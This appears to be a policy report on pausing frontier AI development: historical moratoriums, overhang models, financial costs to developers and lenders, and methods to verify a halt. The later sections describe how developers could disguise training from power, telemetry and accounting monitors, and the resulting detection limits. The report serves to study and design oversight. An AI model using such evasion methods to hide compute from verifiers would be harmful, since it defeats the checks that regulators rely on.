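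Legislators who would accept a six-month pause may refuse one of unknown length. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that an indefinite pause would be much worse than a brief one, and that campaigning for a pause in general makes an indefinite one more likely. *We're not ready* describes repeated pauses, with developers making a small advance after each one, and suggests that this cycle should plausibly last for decades.

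### The gain-of-function pause, 2014 to 2017

The US government has already tried a halt that lasted until new rules existed. It applied to gain-of-function research, which gives a virus new abilities. Fouchier and Kawaoka, for example, made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In the summer of 2014, a government laboratory may have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom near Washington. These incidents made people doubt that laboratories could handle dangerous germs safely, though neither involved gain-of-function research.

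On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The halt covered work that scientists could reasonably expect to make these viruses more harmful, or better able to spread through the air between mammals. Officials set no end date for the halt, and they asked researchers who already had grants or used private money to stop voluntarily.

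The order exempted tests on naturally occurring viruses unless researchers expected the tests to make a virus more dangerous. The head of a funding agency could also exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) paused 21 projects and later let 10 continue, including work on infecting mice with MERS so scientists could test treatments.

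In 2016, NIH decided that a project making hybrid bat coronaviruses, partly in Wuhan, fell outside the pause. It told the researchers to stop if any hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus. Scientists and officials still argue about whether the project should have been exempt.

An advisory board recommended a new review system in May 2016. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, when the health department published its final rules. By early 2019 the new system had approved two flu projects, one led by Kawaoka and one by Fouchier.

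*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* counts the virus pause among the moratoriums that governments lifted quickly, but that pause lasted 38 months. A department writing rules for all advanced AI would have a much harder job than officials who dealt with three kinds of virus. It would also face far more pressure to finish, because the virus pause did not halt any large company's main business.

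### What builds up during a halt

People call the backlog an overhang, meaning the gap between what developers are allowed to build and what they could build if the limits disappeared. It has several parts:

- Chips keep arriving if developers can use them to serve customers.
- Researchers keep having ideas, though many would fail once somebody tested them.
- Developers store customers' conversations and records of their agents' work, unless the order makes them delete this data.
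- Developers keep methods that they found before the halt or during exempt safety research.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out what the chips alone could do. The model again covers the 18 months that a developer would need, without a pause, to get from automated software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts. Compute keeps doubling every six months, even during a halt. Quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research, so the developer's research capacity doubles every year. If it pauses for *D* months at the start and then gives research its old share of compute, it finishes in month *T*, where:

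2^(*T*/12) = 2^(18/12) + 2^(*D*/12) − 1

| Length of pause | Delay to the final milestone | Time from restart to the final milestone |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 18 months |
| 6 months | 2.4 months | 14.4 months |
| 12 months | 5.2 months | 11.2 months |
| 24 months | 12.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 36 months | 21.6 months | 3.6 months |

A six-month pause therefore gains less than three months. A three-year pause gains a larger share of its length, but the developer then does 18 months' work in less than four months.

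Gan doesn't assume that this sprint is harmful. Part of the danger in the model comes from time spent running each system, and a developer that moves faster spends less time at each level. In the model, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points even if nobody learned anything from it. The same pause would raise the probability if it began after about month 13, because a more dangerous system would be running during the pause. These results depend on the assumption that doubling the speed of progress only doubles the monthly danger from advancing, but people who worry about overhang think very fast progress could be disproportionately dangerous.

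### Whether progress would really jump

According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a jump in AI capabilities requires two conditions. First, the limits must end suddenly or developers must find a way around them. Second, developers must be able to catch up with where they would have been without the limits. A halt could end suddenly because it expired, a court struck it down, or a foreign breakthrough frightened the government into repealing it.

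Developers may find it difficult to catch up after a halt. A developer would probably do better with a training run of 10²⁸ operations if it had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. During a halt it would miss that practice, and it might also lose investment and staff. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* points out that in a long halt, lower demand for chips could slow improvements in hardware. Six months would be too short for this to help much.

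In 2023 a researcher searched several hundred graphs of progress in other technologies for overhang and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and, apart from one new record in 1947, did not resume until 1963. Drivers then broke the record repeatedly over two years using jet engines, which engineers had developed for aircraft in the meantime. Even so, the record did not quite return to its old trend.

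The researcher suggested several reasons why overhang is rare. Governments seldom end a ban completely, and investors and skilled workers move elsewhere while it lasts. The ban also reduces demand for the industry's inputs, so suppliers have less reason to improve them.

AI could be an exception for the same reason that fast cars were. Aircraft makers kept buying jet engines whether or not anyone was racing, and AI companies would keep buying chips to serve customers if a pause allowed it. They could move many of those chips to research soon after the pause ended. The search is therefore more reassuring about a pause that shrinks the whole industry than about one that stops only research.

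A government could prevent much of the jump by lifting the limits gradually. In Gan's model, a developer that restarts after a year can follow its original path with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%. Capping its compute at 12.5% would make the developer take the full 18 months. AI Impacts similarly suggests a training ceiling that rises over time.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

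Nuclear testing surged after the halt that began in late 1958. On 22 August that year, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would begin in Geneva. The suspension could be renewed if the talks made progress. Britain made a similar offer. The United States set off 37 devices in Nevada in the seven weeks before the deadline. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November and then stopped too.

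No treaty required the halt, and nobody inspected for compliance. In August 1959 the United States extended its suspension to the end of the year. In December Eisenhower announced that the country would be free to test after that, but promised to give notice first. The halt continued with no end date. American laboratories kept designing weapons, and Eisenhower allowed dozens of experiments with nuclear yields so tiny that he did not count them as tests. France had made no promise, and it exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

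At the end of August 1961 the Soviet government, which had prepared in secret, announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it tested a bomb on 1 September. By the end of the year it had carried out 59 tests, including the largest man-made explosion ever. The United States resumed underground tests on 15 September but did not test in the atmosphere again until the following April. Worldwide, there were 116 tests in 1958, none in 1959, three in 1960, 71 in 1961 and 178 in 1962, the most in any year.

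The surge was partly a response to the crisis over Berlin, so the backlog of untested designs does not fully explain it. The number of tests doesn't show whether weapons caught up with where they would have been without the pause. But the country that had prepared gained a lead of several months. When the United States agreed to ban atmospheric tests in 1963, its military chiefs insisted on staying ready to resume them. Countries that paused AI research would have the same reason to keep their teams and chips ready, which would add to the overhang.

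In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) estimates how quickly a shared AI pause could become fragile. In one example, a country that starts six months behind needs 12 months of secret work to catch up with a paused leader. After two years of pause, it needs only 5.7 months because it has more chips by then, so the leader has less time to detect cheating and respond. In this example, both countries would have reason to keep the agreement for about 19 months, or 32 months if monitoring cost half as much. The AI Futures Project's plan for a US–China agreement includes a five-year pause.

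### Pausing early or late

A pause's starting date can matter as much as its length. A commenter in an online discussion ran the AI Futures Project's forecasting model with the compute for experiments and training frozen from two different dates.

| Compute stops growing | AI fully automates coding | Time from then to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | more than 5 years |
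| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | about 4 years |

A freeze in 2027 delays automated coding by about nine years, and a freeze in 2029 delays it by about one. Under a freeze on growth, developers keep every chip they already have, so the freeze has no effect at first and matters more each year. By 2029 they would already have most of what they needed. If automated coding would otherwise arrive well before 2030, a 2027 freeze would delay it by much less than nine years. The run never lifts the freeze, so it leaves out any jump after a freeze ends.

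*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a short pause can come too early. It describes a "critical window", when models are close enough to a danger for preparation to be most useful but are not yet very dangerous. A six-month pause that ended before this window would delay it without making it longer. If developers were still catching up when they reached the window, they would pass through it faster than if they had never paused. The essay recommends limits that slow progress throughout. It makes exceptions for cases where the danger would arrive without warning or preparation would take longer than slowing down would allow, and supports a full pause in those cases.

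Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* seems to support pausing early. In its model, a 12-month pause at the start, with research compute moved to safety, reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. In another version, safety research triples in productivity as AI models improve, and half of the early knowledge loses its value. Waiting about nine months is then best, but it lowers the final probability only from 30% to 27%. But the model begins when AI can already automate software engineering, so its earliest pause may fall inside the critical window. This comparison also assumes that developers return to their old pace after the pause instead of catching up.

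Leicht, a writer on AI policy, is more concerned about the conditions in which developers would restart. *Press Play To Continue* argues that today's conditions are unusually good because several private companies lead the field, democracies control most of the supply chain, and a shortage of chips keeps progress gradual. Leicht thinks a pause is unlikely to pass, but expects that if one did, Congress would settle for a domestic halt and leave the treaty for later, and development would resume abroad. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), Leicht writes that halting and then resuming in a worse position "seems like a blunder" and prefers to control the speed of progress.

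*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* replies that people who favour audits now and perhaps a pause later have no answer if an audit finds that only a global pause would be safe enough. But a pause that seemed pointless could make the public less willing to accept another one.

The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly because it thinks making the risks very small will take many years. Lifland writes that the American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a long slowdown would probably need an international deal. An early American pause could be useful even if it came before the best time for safety research, because it would give negotiators time and show China that the United States was serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing the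 race, and to try to slow China down.

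## What the pause costs developers and their lenders

Every extra month of a pause costs developers money, because they have promised years of payments to the companies that own their chips. Many of those companies borrowed to buy the chips, so their lenders could lose money too. The cost has four parts:

- revenue from models that developers don't build
- the value that chips lose while they sit idle
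- fixed payments on leases, power and debt
- lower company valuations, which depend on expected progress

These parts overlap. When a developer rents its chips, for example, its fixed payments cover the value those chips lose. A share price already includes the revenue that investors expect from future models, so adding the fall in valuation to the lost revenue would count the same money twice.

### Lost revenue and lower valuations

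Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47% more than in the second. At that level, its revenue over the next four quarters would total about $68 billion. *Anthropic, Amended*, from the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), projects $82 billion if growth slows and $194 billion if it continues at the third quarter's pace. In its first year, a pause that stopped all growth would therefore cost Anthropic $14 billion to $126 billion in revenue.

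Some growth would continue, because businesses are still finding uses for existing models. But revenue could also fall. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. If the best models stopped improving, cheaper ones might soon be good enough for many of these customers.

The Associated Press reported that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November. That is about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so most of the price depends on future growth.

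Share prices have already fallen on much smaller news than a pause. On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, when investors had expected about $70 billion. The gap reportedly came only from a difference in how OpenAI and Anthropic count sales. *Adding It Up: The Other Side of the Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 8% that day, while Oracle fell 6% and Nvidia 3%. A lower share price makes it harder for a company to raise new money, though it doesn't reduce the cash the company already has.

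### Payments that continue during a pause

Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute, according to *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). About $70.7 billion of this is due in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The minimum payments in the table come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and the SpaceX terms come from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

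| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion by April 2036 | Only if Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion by June 2033 | As above, or for any part that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion by 2029 | With 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |

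Anthropic owes the three minimums "regardless of actual usage". If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference, with some exceptions. A research pause would not put the supplier in breach, because the supplier could still deliver every chip it had promised. Anthropic might argue that the pause had defeated the purpose of the contract, but US courts rarely excuse a buyer just because it has less use for what it bought.

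OpenAI's terms are harder to judge because it has not published a prospectus. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI contracts, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Most have no disclosed cancellation terms.

Electricity can also be a fixed cost. Since 2025 the utility AEP Ohio has required new large data centres to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less.

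### What one gigawatt would lose

*Adding It Up: The $40 Billion Gigawatt* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives the costs of a site that the data-centre company IREN is building for Microsoft. The servers cost about $29 million per megawatt and the buildings up to $16 million per megawatt. At those rates, a data centre whose chips and servers draw one gigawatt would cost up to about $45 billion. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, uses a round figure of $50 billion.

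Suppose the chips lose their value evenly over five years, and the owner borrowed the whole $45 billion at 8%. IREN pays between 7% and 9%. Each month:

chip value lost = $29 billion ÷ 60 = $483 million

interest = $45 billion × 8% ÷ 12 = $300 million

IREN's recent three-year contracts bring in more than $20 million per megawatt a year. At $20 million, a gigawatt earns $1,667 million a month. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that electricity takes less than 5% of a typical US site's revenue, so the table's allowance for electricity is $100 million a month.

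| Monthly figures, $ million | Chips idle | Serving customers at the current price | Serving customers at half the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0 | 1,667 | 833 |
| Chip value lost | −483 | −483 | −483 |
| Interest | −300 | −300 | −300 |
| Electricity | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| Result | −783 | +784 | −50 |

Leaving the site idle for six months would cost $4.7 billion, about a tenth of its price. If the owner used the chips to serve customers instead, it would make a good profit charging the current price and roughly break even charging half of that. Staff, maintenance and any minimum payment for unused power would make these results somewhat worse.

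The outcome also depends on the type of contract. CoreWeave recently charged about $40 million per megawatt a year for commitments of three to six months. At half that price, the example owner would still have a surplus of $784 million a month. Microsoft pays IREN only $9.7 million per megawatt a year under its five-year contract. At that price, the owner would fall $75 million short each month even without a pause, though the contract would protect it from a fall in market prices.

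Chips might also lose value faster than the example assumes. They are scarce enough now that CoreWeave recently signed a three-year contract for A100s, which Nvidia launched in 2020. If a pause put many newer chips on the market, few customers would want the old ones.

A developer already bears these costs while its chips do research, which earns nothing at the time. Pausing the research doesn't increase the monthly bill, and using the chips to serve customers instead reduces it. But the developer loses the better model it was counting on to repay the money later.

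### How much research compute customers could use

In Larsen and Dean's example, capabilities research takes 64% of a developer's compute and serving customers takes 21%. Using all the research chips to serve customers would therefore roughly quadruple the supply. If customers kept spending the same total, halving the price would double their use, which would absorb about a third of the research compute. The price would have to fall to a quarter of its original level before customers used all of it, and at that price the gigawatt of compute in the example would lose about $470 million a month.

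Demand may grow quickly enough to prevent such a large fall. Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Despite this growth, chip rental prices did not collapse, and CoreWeave reported an increase of about 25% in July. If demand grew at the same rate and no new chips arrived, customers would need about 38% of the research compute after six months and all of it after 11.

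But new chips would meet much of that growth. Epoch AI's figure also measures capacity rather than demand, includes chips that developers use for research, and reflects newer chips that are better at running agents. Epoch AI expects the growth to slow. A third of research compute at half the current price is therefore a more cautious guess for the first months of a pause.

During a pause, Anthropic could immediately use some of its research chips to serve customers and stop renting short-term capacity, which costs significantly more than capacity under its long-term contracts. It spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter, about half of its compute bill. Ending those rentals would pass the loss to the owners of the rented chips.

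### Who would default first

Anthropic would probably survive a pause of a year or two. At the end of September it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, almost twice the compute payments due over the next year, and it has since raised more by selling shares.

OpenAI depends more on new funding. It projects that it will spend about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). It expects to spend $278 billion more cash than it takes in, even if annual revenue grows from roughly $36 billion to $350 billion. During a pause, OpenAI would have to ask investors to cover that gap while it could not build its next model.

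Among cloud providers, SpaceX could lose business first. From January, Anthropic can give notice to end one of its two agreements with SpaceX, which together will cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month. Bloomberg has reported that Anthropic provides about a third of SpaceX's revenue, so losing an agreement would hurt SpaceX, though it has other businesses.

CoreWeave has fewer alternatives. It owed $46.9 billion at the end of September and paid $846 million in interest during the quarter, four times its operating income of $207 million (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). Operating income understates the cash available for interest because it deducts depreciation on the chips. Still, CoreWeave increasingly relies on customers who pay in advance (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash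 Flow*). CoreWeave expects about $9 billion more from them within three months. Developers unsure whether they could use new chips would be reluctant to pay early.

Oracle is larger and more diversified, but a single customer, OpenAI, accounts for about 45% of its contracted future revenue. Dubitsky (2026), in *AI Patient Zero*, counts $135 billion of debt plus $300 billion of leases and purchase contracts, and argues that Oracle's credit rating, one step above junk, is far too high. Oracle says it has all the funding it needs to deliver its OpenAI contract and expects to generate free cash from the second half of its 2028 financial year, according to Dina (2026), in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*. That funding would let Oracle build the data centres, but Oracle would still be in trouble if OpenAI couldn't pay for them.

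The first defaults would probably come from smaller cloud companies with half-built sites and one or two customers. They have already spent borrowed money, earn little revenue, and need new loans to finish. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments can be terminated or depend on conditions such as a supplier finding finance, premises or permits. For example, $34.9 billion of its deal with the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda doesn't secure a lease. Anthropic could withdraw from some of these projects, leaving the builder and its lenders with the loss.

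A lender can seize the chips when a borrower defaults, but it would be selling them at the same time as other lenders, so loans that looked safe individually could fail together. Traders have already marked down an $18 billion loan for an Oracle data centre in New Mexico to about 90 cents on the dollar.

Some chipmakers and cloud companies are also lenders. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the chipmaker Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to pay rent on its chips. The 9% interest is added to the debt instead of paid in cash, so during a pause Broadcom would be waiting for its money while new orders fell. Google has promised Anthropic up to $20 billion more, but can defer money tied to revenue targets. If a pause caused Anthropic to miss those targets, it could lose this funding when it needed the money most.

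Power suppliers would be among the last to default. Electricity is a small part of a data centre's costs, so an owner would keep paying for it as long as the chips earned anything. A utility would be worse off if it had built a power station for a site that never opened, and it might try to recover the cost from its other customers.

### Compensation and other relief

A government could compensate the owners directly. At $783 million per gigawatt per month, compensating the owners of ten idle gigawatts for a year would cost $94 billion, not counting lost revenue from unbuilt models. The argument for paying is that companies would fight the pause less and fewer lenders would fail. But lenders already charge high interest partly to cover the risk that such an investment fails. Developers who expected compensation would also have less reason to avoid long, inflexible contracts.

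Germany limited such payments when it closed its nuclear plants early. It ordered the closures after the Fukushima disaster in 2011, only months after parliament had extended the plants' lives. Its constitutional court ruled in 2016 that the owners deserved compensation for some of the investments they had made because of the extension, and for some of the electricity they could no longer produce. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion.

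Congress could similarly exclude contracts that developers signed after a pause became a serious possibility. A cutoff of July 2026, when Amodei and more than a thousand others signed the letter on pacing, would exclude the leases that Anthropic began signing around the end of September for chips in dedicated data centres. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the rent on those leases at $125.2 billion over five years. Anthropic would object that the signatories had not asked for a halt.

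The government could instead rent the chips and let universities, hospitals or outside safety researchers use them. Renting a gigawatt of chips would cost $20 billion a year at the three-year price. Letting owners find customers and guaranteeing them only enough revenue to break even would cost much less, about $600 million a year per gigawatt in the half-price case. But a guarantee would encourage owners to keep buying chips, which would add to the overhang when the pause ended. If the government used the chips itself, other countries might suspect it of continuing AI research for the military.

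A payment holiday would cost taxpayers less. In 1934 the Supreme Court upheld a Minnesota law that let courts delay foreclosures during the Depression, as long as borrowers paid a reasonable rent in the meantime. Developers could likewise pay for the chips that serve customers and postpone paying for the rest. However, CoreWeave could not pay its interest if its customers stopped paying, so its lenders, and anyone they had borrowed from, would have to accept a delay too. Chips also lose value much faster than houses do, and those in the example lose a tenth of their original value in six months.

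Without any relief, shareholders and lenders would bear the losses, as they do when other investments fail. Bankruptcy wouldn't destroy any chips, and new owners could buy them cheaply and rent them out at a profit. The main objection to offering no relief is that if lenders and pension funds were losing money every month, they would press Congress to end the pause early, whatever safety researchers had achieved by then.

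### A ban on building data centres

The construction ban that Senator Sanders proposed in March would affect a different group of companies. According to *Section by Section*, it would forbid building or upgrading any facility that develops or runs AI models at scale, as well as any site above 20 megawatts with high-performance servers or liquid cooling. Any law that ended the ban would have to require government approval of AI products before release, prevent job losses from AI, share the industry's wealth with the public and give communities a say over new sites, among other things. The bill would also ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without similar protections.

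A research pause makes existing chips less valuable by putting more of them on the market. A construction ban would make them more valuable, because demand could grow without new supply to meet it. CoreWeave might be able to charge more for its finished sites, but it couldn't build the new ones it has promised customers. If a ban on "upgrading" covers replacing old chips with new ones, even old chips could become more valuable.

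The losses would fall on builders, equipment makers and anyone who had lent money for an unfinished site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt site about $550 million over its lifetime, or $5.5 billion for a one-gigawatt site. That is less than the $9.4 billion cost of leaving a finished one-gigawatt site idle for a year, mainly because owners usually receive the chips near the end of construction. Developers would also owe less than in a research pause. Anthropic, for example, can cancel any part of its Microsoft contract that Microsoft fails to deliver, but in a research pause it would owe the full minimum.

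A construction ban would do little to slow research at first. Epoch AI estimates that a large data centre takes one to three years to build, so a ban would mostly block capacity that developers expected to use only later. But if customers would pay more for existing chips in the meantime, each experiment would cost developers more in lost sales.

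## Checking the halt through compute records and hardware

A pause can cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars a month, so some developers would have a strong reason to continue their research in secret. Outsiders can check for this by counting chips and measuring the electricity the chips use, since they can't watch every researcher. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things outsiders could verify now or soon.

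According to Lifland, auditors have to confirm both that the chips they can see are doing what the developer claims and that the developer isn't using other chips.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Larsen and Dean propose that each developer log all its work, along with the chip-hours, the type of chip and the time. The other details in the log would depend on the kind of work.

| Work | What the log adds |
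|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code and datasets, the agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents the job started |
| Serving customers | Customer account, model, number of tokens, whether the exchange feeds into training, and usually the text |
| Internal inference | Account, model, number of tokens, usually the text, and any research jobs the model launched |
| Checking for misuse | Owner, model, number of tokens, and the work under review |

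An auditor can check some entries in a compute log with arithmetic. At two operations per parameter per token, producing a billion tokens with a 100-billion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10²⁰ operations. A chip doing 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 560 hours. If the log listed 2,000 chip-hours for those tokens, the auditor would ask what the chips did with the rest of the time. The check is rough because serving efficiency varies a lot.

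Next, the developer converts its different chips into a common unit, such as Nvidia H100 equivalents. The conversion rate can change the result. Suppose a developer uses 100,000 H100s for research and 100,000 newer chips to serve customers. A newer chip might do 2.5 times as much training work as an H100, but four times as much serving work. Counting each newer chip as 2.5 H100s puts research at 29% of compute. Counting it as four puts research at 20%, so the developer could meet a 20% cap without changing how it uses its chips. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish their conversion rates, but under a legal cap the regulator should probably set them.

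AI systems and staff then classify the work, using a definition of capabilities research like those proposed for the safety exemption. The company also estimates how much compute is idle, including spare machines, broken machines and new equipment not yet in use. Auditors should look closely at this category, because a chip doing unlogged research would appear idle in the records.

Every two weeks, the company would publish its estimates and methods, a likely error rate, and any discrepancies its outside auditor could not resolve. The auditor would verify the disclosure. Larsen and Dean want companies to face penalties for false figures. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then moving to financial disclosures or a dedicated law. Executives who could be held liable would have a reason to check their staff, though they might lie, or their staff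 might deceive them.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) warns that ambiguous accounting rules create loopholes in laws that use compute thresholds. It also calls for rules that don't discourage companies from reducing risks. If a cap counted dangerous-capability tests as research, for example, a developer might run fewer of them.

### What a 6% error would allow

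Larsen and Dean think their basic system is too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give developers strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under that pressure. This figure is an estimate for a proposed system, not a result from audits of real companies. They published the proposal quickly and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

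Suppose a developer has one million H100-class chips and the auditor's error is 6% of its compute. That is equal to 60,000 chips. If each runs at 40% of its maximum of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, in a 30-day month they perform:

60,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × (2.6 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ operations

This is about three times Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4 and six times the limit in the Sanders–Casar bill. If the 6% applied only to the 150,000 chips that a 15% cap would allow for research, the error would be 9,000 chips, or about 9 × 10²⁴ operations a month.

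A developer could not easily use the whole margin of error in the compute records for one training run, because a job that large is hard to disguise. An auditor is more likely to miss the same amount of compute if it is spread across thousands of small experiments and agents' tasks.

### Counting the chips

A chip registry would list each chip's identifier, owner and location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes inspectors visiting a data centre, reading the identifiers and checking that every chip is there. Counting the chips is simple, but inspectors need a complete list to check the count against. According to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), work on registries and location tracking is still under way. IFP wants the Commerce Department's export-control office to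 track sales of US chips, which would help build a complete list.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest comparing a site's electricity use with what its declared chips should need. An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, so 60,000 of them could draw 42 megawatts before cooling. That would stand out in a supposed warehouse. At a site with a million declared H100s, the same load would add only 6% to the chips' maximum draw, and normal changes in their workload could hide it.

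### Reading the power supply

Power measurements can also show what kind of work a chip is doing. Training and inference use power differently, because only training changes the model's parameters. A verifier can look for the difference without seeing the developer's code or data.

Rahman and Tajdari used the sensors built into Nvidia's chips, which report power, temperature, memory use and similar measurements. Across 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, their software identified training with 98.2% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised work of kinds it had not seen before. In ordinary use, it mistook about 3% of other work for training. At that rate, checking a million chips once each could produce about 30,000 false alarms, even if all of them were doing permitted work.

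These readings pass through hardware and software that the developer controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) note in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the tamper-resistant systems needed to trust such readings do not exist yet.

A verifier could attach its own sensor instead. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded it running 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy. They then tried disguising training in four ways. Their improved detector caught at least 99% of the recordings for three disguises, but only 48% to 88% for the fourth. Adding a check for the brief dip in power when the parameters update raised that to at least 98%.

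The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a developer would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips to do the same work in the same time. But the verifier needs physical access to the chips and probably has to be on site continuously.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a detector that is trained only on permitted work and flags everything else. This suits a halt with a short list of legal activities. On one H200 GPU running a very small model, the detector caught all 188 periods of training hidden among permitted inference, usually within about three seconds.

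The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a million monitored chips would produce about 2.7 million false alarms a day. A single alarm cannot establish the rate, but even a rate a thousand times lower would mean about 2,700 investigations a day. Inspectors would have to monitor a sample of chips or ignore alarms that did not persist. An alarm also shows only that a chip did something undeclared, which might be harmless.

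The recording of permitted work is another weakness. If it leaves out a legal activity, the detector usually raises constant alarms and the verifier notices. But if somebody trains a model during the recording, the detector can learn to accept training and later miss it without warning. Kimpson recommends that verifiers supervise the recording, repeat it on several days, and then test the detector on known examples of training. The examples have to closely resemble the hidden work, because a detector with this flaw may still catch obvious training.

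### One meter for a whole building

Putting a probe on every chip would take a lot of equipment, so a verifier might prefer one meter on the building's power supply. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. This makes the building's power use rise and fall regularly. Responding to customers' requests usually produces a much less regular pattern.

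*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that tracks the rhythm of training in a datacentre's power use, even when the rhythm's speed drifts. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Two readings a second were enough. Of eight ways to hide the rhythm, only extreme versions of one worked well. The best version concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but over a full day the software still caught 87% of runs disguised this way. In small experiments, these disguises nearly doubled or more than tripled the compute needed to reach the same result.

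The researchers had no measurements from a real data centre running a large training job, so performance could differ in practice. Other regular work, such as processing a large batch of documents, might also cause alarms. In the simulations, the software treated smaller training and fine-tuning runs, which used up to a tenth of the AI equipment's power, as normal. The method is therefore better for enforcing a freeze on large runs than for finding small experiments.

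A meter also gives a poor measure of how much computing took place, because the energy used per operation depends on the chip's settings, the number format and the values being processed. Kimpson and colleagues measured these effects on Nvidia A100 chips in their study of covert compute. In the worst case, total energy use could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chips' declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster number format than the declared work. They also constructed a schedule that hid work equal to at least 41% of declared capacity.

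The limit fell to 5.9% if the verifier could rerun the declared work under the same conditions and the developer accepted other restrictions. For a million chips, that would be 59,000, close to the 60,000 in Larsen and Dean's estimate. The two figures measure different things, but both depend on the verifier having much more access than an electricity meter provides.

### Network traffic and links between chips

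Training also creates distinctive network traffic. When several copies of a 100-billion-parameter model train together, each copy has a correction for every parameter to share at each step. At two bytes per correction, that is about 200 gigabytes per copy. A long answer to a customer takes up only a few kilobytes. A verifier could therefore learn a lot about whether chips are training a model from the amount and timing of their traffic, without reading its contents.

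Verifiers could install network taps, devices that copy passing data, to collect this evidence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest taps that save random samples of the data going in and out of the chips. They think tapping the connections between individual chips would be very difficult. Taps between servers or racks are more practical but reveal less. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records a cluster's traffic so that auditors can check it later. So far the gateway is a schematic design and does not address undeclared chips.

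Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise from traffic, because much of it is inference. A verifier might notice the developer repeatedly sending updated parameters to the chips running inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules as the two become more alike.

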